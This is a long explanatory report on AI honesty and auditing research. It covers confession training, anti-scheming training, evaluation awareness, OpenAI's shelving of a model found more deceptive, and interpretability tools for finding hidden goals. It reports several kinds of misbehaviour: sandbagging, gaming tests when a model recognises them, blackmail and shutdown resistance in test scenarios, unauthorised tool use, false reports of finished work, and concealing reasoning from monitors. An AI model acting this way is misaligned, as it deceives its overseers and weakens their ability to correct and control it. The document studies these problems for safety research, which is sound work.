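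Models also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three ordinary models about unwanted traits that nobody had trained them to have. On four of these traits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model gave a specific, alarming confession that did not match any trait the researchers had implanted. The paper also found that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question.

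False confessions matter most when the real fault is rare. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden fault and 80% of those admit it. If 20% of the models without the fault also confess, only about 17% of confessions are true, compared with about 63% if 2.5% of them confess. None of the models in these two studies had OpenAI's confession training, which may change the rates. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, additional training instead made the models less likely to admit those behaviours.

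### Anti-scheming training and evaluation awareness

Confessions deal with misbehaviour after it happens. Another kind of training is meant to prevent scheming, in which a model appears to comply while pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI tested this approach in September 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

Researchers gave models written principles that ruled out covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that the user needs, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then tested the models in situations that differed from the training. The trained models took covert actions much less often, but did not stop altogether. They also recognised more often that they might be in a test, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being watched.

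If a model can tell when it is being tested, test results can overstate how much training has helped. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 10% of test cases before training and in 1% afterwards. If the trained model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it must take covert actions in 5% of the rest. In ordinary use, where there are no tests to recognise, the rate could also be 5%. If so, training would have halved the problem, although the test results suggested a 90% reduction.

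OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In the more serious case, called oversight gaming, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. A model that says a task looks artificial and then does it normally has only engaged in metagaming.

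OpenAI currently measures metagaming from what a model writes in its chain of thought. Astra's reasoning reveals less than the previous model's, so a low count could mean that Astra thinks less about tests or that it writes fewer of these thoughts down. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in evaluations, it did so undetected.

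More realistic tests would help, such as OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary use than an artificial scenario. Tests that developers build after training would also help because the model cannot have learned to pass those particular tests. With either kind of test, a more capable model might still find some difference between the test and real work.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

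OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorization, carrying on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

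Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that would not take unsafe or unauthorised steps. Training that rewards finished work could plausibly encourage a model both to exceed its permissions and to claim that it has finished when it hasn't. OpenAI has not established that this happened, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still plans to investigate the cause.

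It is also hard to tell how much worse the model was. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal did not say which ones.

The decision gives some support to the normal-technology view, because testing before release found a fault and OpenAI cancelled a planned launch as a result. However, honesty did not improve steadily with each new model. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version after Astra was more deceptive.

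### What honest agents would be worth

If AI is a normal technology, honest agents are useful because they help people decide which work to check. An accountant can leave an agent to process invoices if it reliably reports the ones it couldn't match. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the gap between capability and reliability as a major barrier to useful agents. An agent that admits uncertainty and unfinished work narrows this gap in practice, even if it makes as many mistakes as before, because people can correct the mistakes before they do harm.

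On the superintelligence view, truthful self-reports support almost every other safeguard. People can't repeat all the research that AI companies hand to agents, so they depend on what the agents report. An honest model could also tell its developers about a flaw in its training that they had not thought to look for. These benefits would begin well before superintelligence, which matters if there is little time before it arrives.

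Honesty training can also do harm. A model that admits uncertainty too readily is less useful, and staff who receive many false confessions may stop reading them. Developers may trust a model too much because it has learned to sound candid. If they penalise only the lies they detect, training may teach the model to tell lies they can't detect.

### Whether a capable schemer would pass every test

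The two camps disagree most about whether these methods will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and much of the evidence on agents fits their description. People can change how tests score guesses, make tools report failures, and reward models separately for admitting what they did wrong. They can also test each new model and withhold it if it gets worse, as OpenAI did.

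Those who fear superintelligence reply that a capable schemer would behave honestly whenever it might be in a test. Passing would then tell developers nothing about whether it was scheming. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that an honest model would pass their test 95% of the time. If a clumsy schemer would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the model is a schemer to

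(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If a capable schemer would also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, even after a hundred more tests of the same kind.

Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that skilled scheming will not appear in models without warning. Developers would first see models that scheme clumsily, learn what kind of training produces them, and change that training. This is a reasonable hope if progress is gradual and developers find the cause of each failure. It is less reasonable if they just retrain a model until it passes a test for scheming, because the model could pass whether the retraining removed the scheming or only made it harder to detect.

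Confessions face a similar limit. Even a poor grader can favour truthful admissions, as long as it catches enough false denials to make lying score worse on average. If a model became so good at deception that the grader accepted its false denials more often than its truthful admissions, the same reward would train it to lie. Developers can check for this by planting known violations and measuring how many the model admits, though a model that recognised the planted cases could admit only those. To rely on a very capable model's confessions, developers would need evidence that the model does not control, so some researchers look for signs of lying in its internal activity.

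## Interpretability for auditing models

An alignment audit is a structured search for unwanted goals or behaviours that ordinary tests miss. Unlike someone investigating a person, an AI company auditing its own model can record everything that happens inside it as it answers, alter part of it, and run the same conversation again. This record is hard to understand, so interpretability researchers develop methods for interpreting it. They can test these methods by hiding a goal in a model and checking whether auditors who use them find it more often than auditors who only ask the model questions.

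### What an auditor can examine

Every auditor, even one with only black-box access, can question the model, give it tasks and look for odd patterns in its answers. An auditor inside the company may also be able to search the training data for text that could have caused a bad behavior.

White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. The weights are fixed after training and determine how the model responds to any input, but nobody can tell what a model's goals are by looking at billions of numbers. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, so they change with every conversation. The network's layers run in sequence, and each one updates a list of thousands of these numbers for every token. Most interpretability tools are for working out what those lists represent.

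### Probes and lie detection

A linear probe looks for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build a lie detector, a researcher records a model's activations while it lies and while it answers honestly, then fits a formula that separates the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of coefficients fitted to the examples, and b is a constant. To get w·x, the researcher multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds the results. The formula turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of a lie.

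Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and the fitting gave w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5.

| Activations | w·x + b | Estimated chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.25 | 22% |

With a threshold of 50%, the probe would flag the first answer and pass the second. The sum takes so little computing power that a company can run probes on every token while a model is in use.

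Finding the right examples for training a probe is harder. If the lies in the examples are simply false statements, the probe may learn to detect falsehood, and it would then flag honest mistakes too. Labels that separate lies from mistakes, like those in the MASK benchmark, would help. But if researchers got the lies by telling the model to lie, the probe may learn to detect obedience or role-play. Auditors most want to catch a model deceiving people for reasons of its own, and researchers have few confirmed examples of that.

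Probes have had some success detecting misbehaviour that researchers trained into models. *AuditBench* cites earlier work in which probes detected misbehaviour in "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave well until they meet a trigger. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit plans to lie, but miss strategic deception.

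A probe also shows only a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

### Steering, features and words

To find out whether a pattern in the activations affects behaviour, researchers can change it. In steering, they add a multiple of some pattern v to the activations:

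new x = x + αv

Researchers usually get v by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set, such as honest and dishonest answers. The number α sets how strongly they push, and a negative α reverses the direction. They can also swap one pattern for another. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6 instead of 8.

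Probes and steering both require the auditor to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its activation strength. Training favours an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few features describe any one token. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. An auditor can scan the labels for anything unexpected, though training the dictionary takes a lot of compute and the labels can be wrong.

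Other tools turn activations into words directly. The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a choice of next token, which gives a ranked list of words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in full sentences. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words can't, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that methods of this kind take more compute and sometimes produce explanations with no basis in the activations.

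### Searching for a planted goal

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which set up the search for such objectives as a game. They trained a model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers in training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and for answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access to the model then tried to find out what was wrong with it, without knowing what the researchers had planted. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams succeeded.

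This showed that skilled people can find a hidden goal, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. The researchers also couldn't rerun the game with the same people, who now knew the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times.

Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early theory, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps because the agents do not all settle on the same theory. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but something would still have to identify the right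 answer among the ten reports.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were the most important factors in winning. This is the most favourable result for interpretability in any of the auditing games, but it comes from one planted goal, and the researchers tested the agent on the same game they had used to develop it. They also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

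### How much interpretability added on AuditBench

AuditBench allowed a much broader comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, from documents describing it and from example conversations showing it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained some to imitate discreet answers and others to do the same with an added penalty for confessing. There was one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

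An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
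| Forcing the model's reply to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. They get the model to produce text outside its usual role, where its training to be discreet may not apply. The versions that did best also used a helper model to write varied inputs. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than chat, because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of runs, it never tried the raw-text tool.

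On average, white-box tools helped on only one kind of model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | About the same |
| Documents | Penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Some of the losses came from false leads, because models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. For example, in the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output format of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

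Results could differ widely between models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either forced openings or raw text. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped there, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from those messages.

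Differences in how the models learned their behaviour may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Bricken and colleagues. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on the models trained on documents, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues' agent could also search the training data, which can lead an auditor almost directly to a planted goal.

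AuditBench has weaknesses as a simulation of real audits. The agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't count false accusations. Anthropic designed another blind game that mixes three models trained to sabotage work with two ordinary ones, so an auditor can also wrongly accuse an ordinary model. Some of the smaller Qwen models released with AuditBench may also rarely show their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them and found that only seven showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and far more often than the original model.

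### Using the tools on Claude

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers steered it away from recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Questioning the model could have led them to suspect the problem, but steering let them estimate how much the results depended on the model recognising tests.

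Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would change the network's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. To read the activations h at that layer, they calculate

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

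where W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1. The highest scores belong to words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from whatever the activations happen to do in one conversation.

The researchers call the patterns that the lens picks out the "J-space". They compare it to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that the whole brain can use. When they removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. That makes the J-space a promising place to look for deliberate scheming.

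In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the patterns for words that indicate a test. After that, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. Removing so many patterns could disturb a model in other ways, so auditors would need to compare these results with the effect of removing unrelated patterns.

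The lens has also helped to explain behaviour that looked worse than it may have been. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a test in which an auditing agent asked the model to look up anything that interested it, then returned made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these out of its reply and instead described progress in interpretability that it had invented. While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. From the conversation alone, it could have seemed to be protecting Anthropic's reputation. The model still misled the user, but a developer would fix a bad response to suspected manipulation differently from a bias towards the company.

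The lens shows only single tokens, not how they relate to one another. An auditor can therefore misread them, and has to infer from context whether a word describes the model's own behavior or someone else's. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model typed false values into a score file, which is consistent with an intention to deceive. In the Opus 4.5 case, "fake" described text that someone else had written.

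### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the bottled-water model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a comparison model. The logit lens found neither word. However, the researchers knew which two words to count, and someone who didn't know the answer would have had to notice them among others such as "chat" and "assistant".

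A planted goal may be unusually easy to find in a model's internal activity. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues showing that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of that activity. A goal that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. But nobody trains ordinary models to resist confessing, as *AuditBench* did, so a natural fault could be easier to find by asking the model.

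One model that Gurnee and colleagues examined comes closer to a natural case. Other researchers had given it documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding problems. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in the lens at the start of its replies but were almost absent in a comparison model.

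But much of this signal was already present after the model had learned from the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The coding practice strengthened it, and later safety training weakened it. Some of what the lens detected may therefore have come from the model reading about cheating, and a model that discovered cheating entirely on its own might look different inside.

### Pragmatic or ambitious interpretability

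Results like these have divided interpretability researchers over what to aim for. The field's most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer a network completely, so that people could explain what it computes much as a programmer explains a program. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up this goal for what it called pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging research by objective tasks with a clear link to safety. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

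The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, and found that improvement on this measure was a poor guide to whether anyone could use the result. It learned more from practical tasks. It had expected probes built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal, but they did no better than simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

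The team now tries the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. It once investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

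Critics think this approach could prevent the most important discoveries. One commenter on the team's announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who demand a practical benefit would have passed over both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nanda's team accepts that curiosity can lead to breakthroughs and wants part of the field to follow it, but thinks researchers already choose such work more often than its value justifies.

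The division is less sharp in practice. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering on Sonnet 4.5, follows its curiosity in much of its research and uses practical tasks mainly to check the results. The Jacobian lens also came from a basic question about how models organise information, and researchers soon used it in audits.

A deeper disagreement is about what an audit has to establish. Partial understanding of a model can be enough to find a hidden goal, because a single clear clue can tell an auditor where to look. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, since the goal could be in whatever part nobody understands. If safety eventually depends on showing this, useful tools alone won't be enough, and someone will have to make progress on the ambitious approach. The pragmatic approach should give results sooner if developers mainly need to find faults in models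 that are still fairly bad at hiding them.

### Audits for courts, regulators and AI developers

If AI is a normal technology, audits are useful for reasons similar to those for inspecting aircraft or medicines. Developers would use them to find and correct the causes of a model's misbehavior, as in the Opus 4.5 example. After an accident, a court might ask whether the company could have found the fault beforehand, and a record of the audit would help answer that. A regulator could also test auditors on models with planted faults. If an auditing firm finds 60% of them, its clean report on another model leaves considerable doubt about whether that model has faults.

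Narayanan and Kapoor regard the ability to inspect a model's internals as one of the defender's advantages against deception. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model through invented situations and read the activations each time, while the model can't examine its auditors in the same way. Outside auditors share the advantage only if the company gives them access. AuditBench suggests, though, that good questioning would find most ordinary faults, so auditing is worth more on this view than interpretability.

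If superintelligence is coming, a capable scheming model could pass every behavioural test, and its internal activity might be the only evidence it could not easily fake. Audits would be most urgent for the models that companies use to build new models, because a hidden goal in one could spread to the next. Steering, probes and the Jacobian lens already exist, so auditors could use them even if superintelligence were only a year or two away. A complete account of how a network works would probably come too late.

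### Whether a model could hide from the tools

The tools will keep working only if the important parts of a model's thinking take a form that people can read and the model can't disguise them. Gurnee and colleagues tested part of this by asking Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a given subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 subjects, the forbidden subject appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial. Claude was somewhat better at suppressing the subject when given other instructions. Developers could repeat this test on each new model, as OpenAI does for models' control over their written reasoning, and treat a sharp improvement in suppression as a warning.

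The model might not need to hide anything, because many practised skills bypass the J-space. When researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might escape the lens in the same way. More capable models could also develop concepts that people have no words for.

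Audits done by AI agents also depend on those agents being reliable. In a comment on Bricken and colleagues' work, a reader asked what would happen if one misaligned model audited another trained in similar conditions. The auditing model might miss the fault, or find it and not report it. Auditors can test for this by having an agent audit copies of itself with planted faults, but the agent might recognise that the faults were planted, as it might with planted violations in tests of confessions.

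Developers could also ruin this evidence by training on it. Training a model until a lie probe stops firing could teach it to evade the probe, just as OpenAI's penalties taught models to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning. Some training of internal activity does seem to help. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. On a test of whether it would admit that an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens, and when the researchers removed those patterns, the score rose back to 0.22. In this case the words reflected a real change in behaviour, but a company that rewarded a model just for having such words in its activations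 might produce the words without making the model more honest. Its auditors would then see misleading signs of honesty.

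## Research that helps tell the two futures apart

Monitoring, reliability engineering, honesty training and interpretability all aim to prevent harm. Measurement helps less directly, by showing which view of AI's future is closer to the truth while people can still act on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make finding this out a major goal. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that policymakers should consider what evidence a policy would produce when deciding whether to adopt it. For example, open models let outside researchers study AI's risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

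### What it would be worth to know

In the invented example of three kinds of research, a funder who thinks the two futures equally likely does best with general work, which has an expected value of 5.5. A funder who knew the future would choose normal-only work if AI stays normal, worth 9, and superintelligence-only work if it doesn't, worth 10. These average 9.5, so knowing the future is worth up to 9.5 − 5.5 = 4.

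Real evidence is noisy, so suppose a test points to the right future 80% of the time. If it points to superintelligence, the funder's probability of superintelligence rises from 50% to 80%, and superintelligence-only work has an expected value of 8. If it points to a normal future, that probability falls to 20%, and normal-only work has an expected value of 7.4. The average is 7.7, so the test is worth 2.2.

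| How often the test is right | Expected value with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 4 |

A test that is right 54% of the time is worth nothing, because general work would be the best choice whatever the result. Delay also reduces a test's value. If the result of the 80% test arrives after the funder has spent half the budget, it can improve only the other half and is worth 1.1. If nobody is willing or able to change course, even a perfect test is worth nothing.

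The 80% test would still help in both futures. A funder who followed it would get 7.2 on average if AI is normal and 8.2 if superintelligence comes, compared with 6 and 5 from general work. This is the argument for treating measurement as a robust agenda. But one time in five, the funder would follow a wrong result and end up with research worth 0 or 1, a risk that general work doesn't carry.

### Why the two views are hard to separate

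Evidence can separate the views only if it is much more likely on one than on the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if superintelligence is coming / chance if AI is normal)

Suppose the two views start out equally likely. A finding that has a 90% chance of appearing if the superintelligence view is right, and an 80% chance if the normal-technology view is right, raises the probability of superintelligence only to 53%, which would not change the funder's choice. If those chances were 60% and 20%, the finding would raise it to 75%.

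The two camps have had trouble finding evidence of the stronger kind. According to their joint statement in Asterisk, some of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. They ended the statement by promising to keep working together on metrics that would distinguish the two futures, but they do not appear to have published any yet. A selective list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, which runs to August 2026, includes work on evaluating agents but no joint metrics.

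Both camps made the statement's predictions, so these can test both camps' judgement but can't favour either camp. The signatories thought that AI might match human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. That looks plausible so far. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes popular benchmarks reaching their limits within two years, with their replacements already nearly at theirs.

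The signatories also expected that AI might still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029, and agents still did in 2026. Their prediction that AI would probably be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029 looks less secure. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Whether that counts as independent discovery depends on how much people did to choose the problems and check the proofs.

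### Forecasting: parity with skilled people

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance limits success at these tasks so much that trained people are already near the best possible performance. Their opponents did not share either prediction.

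Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still forecasting better than AI. It projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

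This does not quite refute the prediction. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions covered subjects such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing startups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Narayanan and Kapoor also specified that AI would have to beat trained people, particularly those in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Good human forecasters already use AI for research, so a fair test would compare an AI working alone with a team of people using AI.

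Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also implies parity. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If AI instead pulls well ahead of the best teams over the next year or two, the argument fails. AI may have room to do that. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 finding that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit, although the best ones may be near it.

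AIs that forecast well on simple questions may not do as well on the questions that matter most for policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs from about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

### Persuasion: a clear win on a different question

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

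The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still about 4 points behind after they had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

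Neither result meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition. People give up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and giving £1 to charity barely goes against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in their 2025 essay, in which people could give up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation.

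The reasoning behind the prediction holds up less well than the prediction itself, because expert human persuaders were clearly not near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that human slowness matters in only a few real-world tasks, but text persuasion seems to be one of them. AI's messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor said they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as impatience. Typing speed could count as one of those limits, but a campaign using AI would still have the advantage.

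Researchers could run a better test by asking people to accept a deal that was clearly bad for them, with stakes large enough to matter. They could refund the losses afterwards, but they would have trouble making the stakes both realistic and ethical.

### What each view would lead one to expect

Other kinds of evidence are also relevant to the dispute. Some of the expectations in this table come from the two camps' writing, and the rest follow from their arguments.

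| Evidence | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores reach expert level, but jobs change much less | Scores reach expert level, and tests of AI research give useful warning |
| Time horizons | Agents complete longer software tasks but struggle with messier work | Agents progress to research projects that take people weeks or months |
| Long, open-ended tasks | Poor judgement persists through several generations of models | New models soon overcome it |
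| Company figures on AI research | Coding speeds up far more than overall progress | Overall progress speeds up with each new model |
| Feedback loops | Gains from using AI to improve AI shrink with each round | Gains grow with each round |
| Adoption | Use deepens over decades | Use may also look gradual until shortly before strong AGI |

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of which future is coming because both camps expect them to rise. The camps disagree about how much useful work higher scores will bring. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and useful work but treats it as smaller than they do, and it regards some research engineering tests as important evidence about how soon AI could automate its own development.

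METR's software tasks can't reliably measure the longest time horizons. Kapoor and colleagues note that horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap closed quickly, it would be better evidence for the superintelligence view than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

### Long tasks with no answer key

Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers test agents on a few long, messy, real-world tasks and study the records closely. A benchmark can overstate an agent's ability because any task precise enough to score automatically is also easy to train on. It can also understate that ability, for example if an agent that could have done the work gets stuck on a CAPTCHA. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such obstacles and let the agent continue.

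Their project, CRUX, began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for development. Nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

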